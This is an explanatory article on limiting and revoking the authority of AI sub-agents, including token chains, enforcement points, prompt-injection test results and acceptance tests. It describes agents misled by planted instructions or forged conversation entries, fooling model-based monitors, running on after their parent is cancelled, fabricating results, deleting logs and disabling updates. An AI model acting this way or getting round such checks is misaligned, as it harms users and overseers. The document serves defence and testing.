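For a deposit, approval of one exact payment is safer than a general payment token. Zhou and Zhang's SUDP system ties the user's approval to a standardized description of one operation. A separate program, the custodian, holds the credentials, checks that the request matches the approval, and then carries out the operation. The employee would approve a payment of 1,000 euros to Harbour House's account, and the booking sub-agent could trigger that payment without having the card details. *Credential Delegation for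 AI Agents*, an individual IETF draft from July 2026, also keeps the underlying OAuth tokens away from the agents.

Which sub-agent makes the request then matters less, because the approval fixes the payee and the amount. The custodian must be online and must refuse to use the same approval twice. It can't protect against an employee approving an account number from a forged email.

### Expiry

A short lifetime limits how long a token stays useful after someone steals it or the employee changes her mind. But if each token in a delegation chain gets a fresh lifetime, the lifetimes add up, just as fresh running times do.

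Suppose the employer's search service charges for each search. At 10:00 the orchestrator receives a 15-minute token for it, and a moment later the employee withdraws her permission. If nobody checks for withdrawals, the orchestrator can still obtain a token for the venue-research sub-agent just before 10:15, and that sub-agent can obtain one for a reader just before 10:30.

| Token | Latest issue | Expiry with a fresh 15 minutes | Expiry if no child can outlive its parent's token |
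|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 10:00 | 10:15 | 10:15 |
| Venue research | Just before 10:15 | 10:30 | 10:15 |
| Reader | Just before 10:30 | 10:45 | 10:15 |

If each new token gets a fresh lifetime, the reader can keep searching for almost 45 minutes after the withdrawal. If no token can expire later than its parent, the limit is 15 minutes. In general, a chain of *n* tokens, each with a lifetime of *L*, can keep authority valid for up to *n* × *L* under the first rule, but only up to *L* under the second.

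The formats differ on this rule. Niyikiza's draft requires it. Madden explains that macaroons have the same effect if their caveats include expiry times, because the earliest one applies. RFC 8693 has no such requirement, and both examples in its appendix would break the rule. *Transaction Tokens* forbids replacing an expired token but lets a replacement outlive the token it replaces. Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend limiting the number of replacements in that case. Without a limit, a single agent could keep renewing its authority indefinitely.

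An authorization server can also prevent the 45 minutes by checking for withdrawals at every exchange. It would refuse any request after 10:00, and all the tokens already issued would expire by 10:15. This is an advantage of exchange over local narrowing, in which the orchestrator can keep making tokens without involving the server. RFC 8693 leaves the details of the check to each organisation, and *Transaction Tokens* makes it optional.

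Short token lifetimes cause problems for slow jobs. The booking sub-agent may have to wait a day for Harbour House's reply, and under the stricter rule its token can't last longer than the orchestrator's. A token that covers the whole wait would give a thief a day to use it. It is better for the sub-agent to wait without a payment token and request one when the reply arrives, since the server can then check that the employee still wants the room.

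The employer should avoid giving sub-agents refresh tokens, which programs use to obtain new access tokens. According to Jones and colleagues, a server typically doesn't issue them in a token exchange, but can when a program needs access after the original credential has stopped working. Giving one to a sub-agent would undo the rule that its access must not outlast the parent's token.

Even in 15 minutes, a misled sub-agent could make dozens of payments, so expiry must be combined with the limits on spending and irreversible actions.

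### Cascading revocation

When the employee withdraws the orchestrator's authority, its sub-agents should lose theirs too. Security engineers call this cascading revocation, and it requires a way to find every token derived from the orchestrator's.

Token exchange doesn't provide this by itself. It leaves the old token valid and doesn't closely link it to the new one. A server that revokes a token may also revoke those issued from it, but Jones and colleagues leave that to each implementation. Revoking the orchestrator's token could therefore leave the booking sub-agent able to pay. To prevent this, the authorization server has to record which token it exchanged for each new one, and the services have to check with the server whether a token is still valid.

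A revoked token's descendants are easier to find when every child token arrives with its ancestors. A service that checks one of Niyikiza's chains receives the orchestrator's token along with the booking sub-agent's. If the orchestrator's token is on a list of revoked tokens, the service can reject the whole chain, and nobody has to know how many sub-agents the orchestrator started. However, Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the draft and only sketches this method as something a companion document may define. He accepts weaker revocation so that services can check tokens without a server, and recommends short token lifetimes instead.

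Every narrowed copy of a macaroon contains the original's identifier, *m*, so if the payment service stops accepting *m*, all the copies fail at once. The booking sub-agent's copy can be revoked on its own only if the orchestrator added a distinguishing caveat, such as a serial number, before handing it over.

A list of revoked tokens works only if services have a recent copy. The September 2026 version of *Agent Delegation Chain* combines offline checking with status lists, which show whether a token is still valid. If the payment service fetches the list every five minutes, a revoked token may keep working for up to five minutes, compared with 15 if the service relies on expiry alone. If the service loses its connection, it must either use an old list or refuse all payments. Refusing is reasonable for a deposit, because the employee can pay it herself, but an old list is probably good enough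 for web searches.

### Sub-agents with two parents

Cascading revocation is straightforward in a tree, where every sub-agent has one parent. But a sub-agent can also have several parents, as Surapani and colleagues note. Suppose the employer runs an invoice-checking agent that works for both the workshop's orchestrator and the finance department. If the employee cancels the workshop, the invoice checker should lose access to the workshop's invoices but keep checking the others.

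Zhou and Zhang report how a system called VERA handles this case. VERA treats delegations as links in a graph. Revocation removes one link, and a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent authorization path remains valid. Finance's link to the invoice checker survives because it doesn't depend on the orchestrator. If that link had come from the catering sub-agent instead, it would fail along with the first, because the catering sub-agent's authority also comes from the orchestrator.

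The rule needs care if the two parents gave different permissions. The finance department's grant lets the invoice checker read finance's invoices, but not the workshop's. If the software stored one combined set of permissions for the agent, the remaining link could keep all of them in force after the other is removed.

Giving the invoice checker a separate token from each parent solves this. It would use the orchestrator's token for workshop invoices and finance's token for the rest, and revoking one would leave the other unchanged. Niyikiza's draft works this way, since a service checks each request against a single path from the first token to the last. Separate tokens also make the invoice checker less likely to act as a confused deputy, because each request shows whose authority it is using.

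### Sub-agents that keep running

Revoking a token doesn't stop the sub-agent that holds it. Services that require the token will refuse its requests, but the sub-agent can still use tools that need no token and information it has already read. Stopping the orchestrator may not stop the sub-agent either. Engineers call a process an orphan if it keeps running after its parent has ended.

Suppose the employee cancels the workshop when the invitations sub-agent has sent 8 of its 20 emails. The orchestrator stops at once, but if the sub-agent runs separately and its token is still valid, it can send the other 12. Revoking the token prevents that only if the mail service checks the token for each message. If the sub-agent has already queued all 20 emails and the service checked the token only when they were queued, the remaining guests will still receive theirs.

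Zhou and Zhang list related cases. A sub-agent can keep working after its parent changes plans, a stored copy of a document can remain after access to the original is lost, and a retry can carry out an action twice if nobody knows whether the first attempt succeeded. For the workshop, if the booking sub-agent schedules a deposit on Wednesday for Friday, the deposit needs a second check on Friday, when the money moves.

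The software that starts the agents should therefore keep a list of running sub-agents, their tokens and any actions still waiting. When the employee cancels, it can close down the work in this order:

1. Refuse all requests for new tokens and new sub-agents.
2. Revoke the existing tokens.
3. Stop the running sub-agents, including those further down the chain.
4. Cancel queued emails and scheduled payments.
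5. Ask the services about any action whose outcome is unknown, and tell the employee what has already happened.

The first step has to come before the third, or a sub-agent could start another sub-agent just before the software stops it. When agents can narrow tokens locally, it isn't enough for the server to refuse new ones, because an agent can make its own. The services also have to reject any chain that includes a revoked token.

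An orchestrator crash is harder to handle than a cancellation because nobody tells the sub-agent to stop. One remedy is for the orchestrator to confirm every few minutes that it still needs the booking, and for the server to renew the sub-agent's token only after a recent confirmation. With five-minute tokens, the sub-agent would lose its authority within about five minutes of the last renewal. The software should still check the outcome of any payment that was under way.

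Some sub-agents should keep running after the program that started them has ended, but only while the authority behind them lasts. Tuecke and colleagues give the similar example of a file transfer that runs overnight. A workshop sub-agent could collect guests' replies over the weekend after the orchestrator has shut down, provided the employee has allowed this and the software still lists the sub-agent so that she can stop it.

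## Enforcing the limits and testing them

A cancelled sub-agent stops sending emails only if software refuses its next request. Mandates and ceilings also need software to enforce them. The component outside the model that allows or refuses each action is called the enforcement point. When the invitations sub-agent asks to send an email, the enforcement point either forwards the request to the mail service or returns a refusal.

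### Where the check belongs

Operating systems have long had a component of this kind, the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource. Li and colleagues apply Anderson's three criteria for a reference monitor to AI agents. Programs must not be able to bypass it or tamper with it, and people must be able to verify that it works.

An agent can bypass a check attached to a single tool if it can reach the same resource by another route. The booking sub-agent, for example, might pay through the payment tool, through a form on the venue's website or with a script that contains the card number. For payments, the simplest solution is to store the card details only in the enforcement point, so that the sub-agent can't pay through the browser or the shell.

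Other resources need a check at a lower level, where the different routes to them meet. Zhou and Zhang describe one system that intercepts a browser's web requests and another that confines the processes behind an agent's tools. Both can catch actions that a check inside the agent's own software would miss. But at that level an order for lunch looks much like any other web request, so somebody must work out which requests correspond to which parts of the mandate.

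**Tampering.** The agents must not be able to change the rules, the spending record or the clock. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, all three coding agents resumed a saved conversation and treated a forged entry in it as a message from the user. They also accepted whatever time a tool returned. An enforcement point that checked the conversation for approvals could therefore find one that the employee never gave, and one that relied on the agent's clock could accept an expired mandate. The enforcement point needs its own records and clock, under an account the agents can't write to.

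**Verification.** Administrators should be able to read and test the enforcement point's code to establish which requests it will allow. The program behind *Bounded Agents* has about 2,500 lines, few enough for a small team to review. Nobody can review a language model this way. Li and colleagues found that a model-based permission monitor received text that the supervised agent controlled.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. The second agent may catch some mistakes, but it shouldn't be the only check, because planted text that misleads the first agent may also mislead the second.

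According to Li and colleagues, a limit written in the prompt meets none of Anderson's criteria. A sandbox does better, but it usually puts a single boundary around everything inside it. If all five workshop agents share a sandbox, it can keep them away from the employee's other files and still let the catering sub-agent use the booking sub-agent's token.

### Checking again at every step

Some systems check permissions only once, when an agent starts. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that sorts customer-support tickets. An organisation grants the agent broad access at start-up and adds a scheduling component from another company. An attacker takes over that component. Because the agent still relies on its earlier permissions, the attacker can use account functions that should require a new check each time, and then reach the agents that handle billing and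 refunds.

Work also needs a new check whenever it passes from one party to another. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that reads records, has an outside service process them, shows a draft to a reviewer and delivers the finished report. Each step needs its own permission, since the right to read a record doesn't include the right to send it anywhere. In the workshop, the catering sub-agent may read the guests' dietary needs, but the enforcement point has to check what the sub-agent sends to the caterer.

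The facts behind a permission can change too. If a guest's address changes after the invitations sub-agent has prepared an email, the earlier approval covers the wrong address. Zhou and Zhang separate information that may influence a decision from the authority to make it. The booking sub-agent may read in an email from Harbour House that the venue has a new bank account, but the email can't authorise a payment to that account. The enforcement point should keep comparing every payee with the account the employee confirmed.

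Software has to do most of this checking, because people stop reading approval requests when they come often. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also warns about this.

### One payment from proposal to log entry

Suppose the booking sub-agent wants to pay Harbour House its deposit of 1,000 euros. *Bounded Agents* requires an action to meet six conditions, and if any of them fails, the enforcement point refuses the action. For the deposit, the process could go like this:

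1. **Proposal.** The sub-agent calls the payment tool with the payee, the amount and the booking reference. It has no card details.
2. **Identity.** The enforcement point confirms that the request comes from the booking sub-agent and finds its place in the delegation chain, below the orchestrator and the employee.
3. **Scope and ceilings.** It checks that the mandate covers this payee and amount, that the payment doesn't complete a forbidden combination of actions, and that enough money is left. It reserves the 1,000 euros in the same step.
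4. **Context.** It checks that the request belongs to this workshop and to the current version of the rules, so that nobody can reuse a request from another session.
5. **Approval.** It works out whether the payment needs a person's consent and, if so, looks for a valid approval.
6. **Purpose.** It compares the payment with the task that the employee declared at the start, which includes booking a venue.
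7. **Log.** It checks that the log is available and writes an entry. If it can't reach the log, it refuses the payment.
8. **Payment.** It adds the card details and sends the request to the payment service.

For the fifth step, *Bounded Agents* calculates an impact score for each action *a*:

*I*(*a*) = *w*₁ × irreversibility + *w*₂ × blast radius + *w*₃ × data sensitivity.

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and the organisation chooses the weights and the threshold. Suppose the employer's administrators weight the factors equally and require approval above 0.4. If the deposit scores 0.8 for irreversibility, 0.3 for blast radius and 0.2 for sensitivity, its impact is about 0.43, so the employee has to approve it. Her approval works once and includes a hash of the exact action and its details. If the sub-agent changes the amount to 1,100 euros, the hash no longer matches.

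With shortened hashes, the log entry could look like this:

```json
{
  "entry": 214,
  "chain": ["employee", "orchestrator", "booking-sub-agent"],
  "action": "pay",
  "payee": "harbour-house",
  "amount_eur": 1000,
  "policy_version": 7,
  "approval": "a83f",
  "decision": "allow",
  "previous_entry_hash": "5c1e"
}
```

The last field of each entry contains a hash of the previous entry. If somebody alters or removes an entry in the middle of the log, the hashes stop matching. The remaining hashes still match if somebody cuts off the end of the log, so an administrator should regularly save the latest hash somewhere else.

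The enforcement point writes this entry before it pays, so the entry shows only that the payment was allowed. The enforcement point should add a second entry when the payment service replies. It should also record refusals, since a sub-agent that suddenly tries to pay five strangers may have read a planted instruction.

### Testing enforcement against a compromised agent

*Bounded Agents* tests its enforcement without relying on the model to obey an attack, much as the inheritance experiment did with a script. The agent starts a normal task from AgentDojo, the public collection of injection tests. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserts the attacker's tool call as if the model had chosen it.

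The test paired user tasks with attacks in 609 combinations across office work, banking, travel and team messaging. Without enforcement, between 75% and 100% of attempts to send data or money to an outsider succeeded, depending on the setting, and enforcement stopped all of them. It also reduced the success rate of attacks meant to delete or destroy something from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attacks meant to manipulate records from 90.5% to 12.1%.

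Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In fourteen of them, the enforcement software couldn't distinguish the attack from the user's task. For example, it classed creating a calendar event as "writing", so an attacker could create one whenever the user's task involved writing. The other four attacks deleted a file after reading one. The list of forbidden combinations didn't include that pair of actions, although by the paper's own measure the list covered 100% of the outcomes its author had set out to prevent.

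A second test used InjecAgent, a public set of 1,054 attacks, without running a live model. Each case supplies a prepared history of the agent's actions, and the software decides whether to allow the attacker's next tool call. Without enforcement, the test counts every attack as a success.

| Attacks that succeeded | No enforcement | Full list of forbidden pairs | One pair missing |
|---|---|---|---|
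| Data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |

The 0% mainly confirms that the program applies its rules correctly, as DelegateGuard's perfect score did, because the list forbids the combinations that data theft requires. The last column again shows how much the results depend on a complete list.

The method works by forbidding combinations of actions, so it could not stop the 308 direct-harm attacks that needed only one action the agent was allowed to take. Stopping these attacks requires checking the details of the action, such as the payee or the amount.

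Enforcement also blocks legitimate work. The paper measured this on 949 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has since had successors. In strict mode, the software refused every action that needed approval. In interactive mode, a simulated person supplied the missing approvals.

| Tasks completed | No enforcement | Strict mode | Interactive mode |
|---|---|---|---|
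| Office work | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Team messaging | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Overall, the share of completed tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points in strict mode and by 8.6 in interactive mode. In banking, the agent in strict mode failed to complete more than a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Interactive mode is closer to how the workshop would run, but the simulated person is always available to respond, while a real person might be in a meeting when the venue's deadline passes. Since interactive mode supplies the approvals, most of its remaining loss presumably comes from the other checks refusing legitimate actions.

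*Bounded Agents* also compares its system with Progent, which checks individual tool calls against a written policy. With policies written by hand, Progent stopped all the attacks in the settings where both systems ran. It completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks, slightly more than the paper's system did in interactive mode. Careful rules about individual tools may therefore work just as well for a single agent. The main reason to use the more elaborate system is what it adds for chains of agents, which this comparison didn't test.

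**Delay.** The check took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases on an otherwise idle laptop, excluding network traffic and writing the log. Individual runs reached 0.66 milliseconds when the laptop was busy. Even a much longer delay would hardly matter for a venue deposit.

All these results come from one independent researcher, Xabier Muruaga, who published the code and data so others can repeat the tests. Muruaga wrote the rules for each setting and corrected defects in them before the final runs, so an employer's first set of rules would probably do worse. The inserted attack was a single fixed sequence, whereas a real attacker could spread an attack over many steps and adapt to refusals.

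Most of the tests concern one agent using tools. Only 99 of the 3,154 test cases involve delegation, and Muruaga designed them all. They cover chains of two to eight hand-overs, with 23 actions that the software should allow and 76 that it should refuse. The software decided all 99 correctly. This is decent evidence that it works as Muruaga intended, but it doesn't show how well the software would work with real sub-agents that pass work to one another.

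### What a correct check lets through

Even a flawless enforcement point can only check an action against the rules it has. If the booking sub-agent pays Harbour House the agreed 1,000 euros but books the room for 12 April instead of 12 March, the payee and amount are correct. Adding the date to the approval would catch this mistake, but no rule of that kind would catch a rude invitation sent to the right address.

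The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case with an agent that installs security updates. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has write access to the whole file system. Narrower permissions would have prevented this, so after any harmful action it is worth asking whether the mandate could have been tighter.

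An agent can also stay within its mandate while pursuing the wrong goal. The same guidance mentions an agent that has to keep a system running as much as possible and switches off security updates to avoid restarts. Similarly, an orchestrator with instructions to keep costs down might invite only 12 of the 20 guests. The invitations sub-agent's ceiling of one invitation per guest wouldn't prevent this, because it only sets a maximum. Somebody has to compare the result with the original request to catch the omission.

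False reports are harder to notice, because the agent that acts on them does nothing wrong. In another of the Directorate's scenarios, parts of a system fail, some agents make up results, and other agents accept these results as true. Suppose the page with Harbour House's room sizes doesn't load, and the venue-research sub-agent reports that the room holds 20 people when it holds 12. The orchestrator accepts the report, the employee approves the deposit, and every check passes.

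The Directorate recommends that agents show where the key parts of an answer came from. For the deposit, the approval request could include the venue's own statement of capacity, fetched by ordinary software, so that the employee could compare it with the sub-agent's summary.

The guidance also suggests requiring approval from several agents for moderate-risk actions, and from a person as well for high-risk ones. Agents that run on the same model and read the same false report tend to react alike, so approval from several of them is a weaker safeguard than approval from several people.

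### An acceptance test

Before the employee gives the agents real money, her employer's administrators can test the limits with a card in test mode and made-up recipients. A script should issue each request, as in the audit of inherited permissions.

The administrators should first test a payment that the mandate allows. If that payment fails, later refusals prove little, because a broken payment tool refuses every payment.

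| Test | Action | Expected refusal | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess scope | The booking sub-agent pays 10 euros to a venue other than Harbour House | The enforcement point rejects the payee | A charge on the test card |
| Excess depth | One of venue research's two readers starts a helper | The software starts no agent and issues no token | A sixth sub-agent becomes a seventh in the list of running agents |
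| Sibling overspending | With 1,000 euros left, booking asks for 800 and catering for 700 at the same moment | The enforcement point refuses one of the two requests | Two charges, 1,500 euros in total |
| Expired parent | The catering sub-agent places an order one minute after the orchestrator's authority has expired | The enforcement point rejects the order, whatever expiry the sub-agent's own token shows | The order reaches the test recipient |
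| Relayed request | Venue research, which has no card, asks booking to pay a deposit that the employee hasn't approved, and booking tries | The enforcement point finds no approval for the payment | A charge without an approval |
| Missing log | An administrator disconnects the log, and booking attempts a permitted payment | The enforcement point refuses to act without a record | The payment goes through |

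For each refusal, the log should show which rule the enforcement point applied, because a payment that fails due to a typo in the test account number doesn't show whether the limit works. In the last test, the administrators have to check the error message and the card's transactions instead.

Administrators should run the sibling test many times, because the two requests conflict only if they arrive close together. The relayed request is worth repeating through the orchestrator, which may have wider permissions than the booking sub-agent. For the scope test, they should try every way money could leave, including through the browser and the shell.

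They should also test whether the agents can tamper with the controls. A script running under the sub-agents' account can try to raise the 1,000-euro limit, approve its own payment and delete a log entry. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents have no write access to logs, so the deletion should fail even if the orchestrator attempts it.

### What official and industry guidance asks for

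The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is the most specific about sub-agents. It notes that agents may start sub-agents or extend delegation chains in ways that operators can't always see. It recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic identity, that agents authenticate themselves to one another, and that a central service decide on each action. It also recommends that organisations separate roles such as orchestrator, reader and "actuator" (the agent that carries out actions), and set an expiry on delegations.

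One recommendation comes close to the acceptance test: agents should not begin "unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". Read literally, this would allow an unapproved hand-over with an expiry and a record, which is probably not what the agencies meant. An employer should require approval, an expiry and a record.

The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Looking for venues clearly qualifies, but paying a deposit may not, so an employer that follows the advice strictly would leave the payment to the employee.

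NIST has so far published more questions than requirements. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf, how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need, and how to make its log tamper-proof. The draft doesn't mention sub-agents. It proposes a project to produce a practical guide with worked examples.

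The web page for *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), was still inviting comments in November 2026. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order directed US agencies to use instead of "Artificial Intelligence". In its blog post, NIST wants authorisation to narrow as one agent passes it to the next.

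NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists multi-agent systems as one of five proposed uses, separately from single-agent systems. The only draft controls on the page are for predictive AI, in an annotated outline.

OWASP's top ten risks for agentic applications include identity and privilege abuse, an entry that covers much of what can go wrong between agents. Astrix's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10 Just Dropped*, a security vendor's blog summary, describes the risk as attackers exploiting inherited credentials, delegated permissions or trust between agents. The Nexus Guard's *OWASP Just Ranked Agent Identity Abuse as the #3 Risk* gives one of OWASP's examples, in which a privileged agent shares its full credentials with a less privileged one. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* recommends limiting credentials to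 one task and a short time, and authorising every action. PointGuard AI sells software that does this, but its advice agrees with that of the government agencies.

| Guidance | What it asks about sub-agents | Closest acceptance tests |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | A separate identity, an expiry and a recorded chain for each hand-over, and a decision for each action | Excess depth, expired parent, missing log |
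| Booth and colleagues | Nothing specific, but how to limit and record what an agent does for someone else | Excess scope, missing log |
| NIST, blog post | Authorisation that narrows as agents delegate | Excess scope |
| OWASP, as vendors summarise it | Protection against inherited credentials and misplaced trust between agents | Excess scope, relayed request |

Neither the draft by Booth and colleagues nor the blog post mentions a budget that several agents share. An employer relying on these documents could check each sub-agent's permissions thoroughly and still miss the sibling test.

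All of these tests assume that one organisation controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report that the Australian government funded but does not necessarily endorse, distinguishes this situation from two others, in which several organisations run agents under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. With each step, more of the necessary controls are outside any one organisation's reach. The workshop's administrators control their own agents but not the caterer's ordering agent, so in dealings with that agent they can test only what the catering sub-agent sends.
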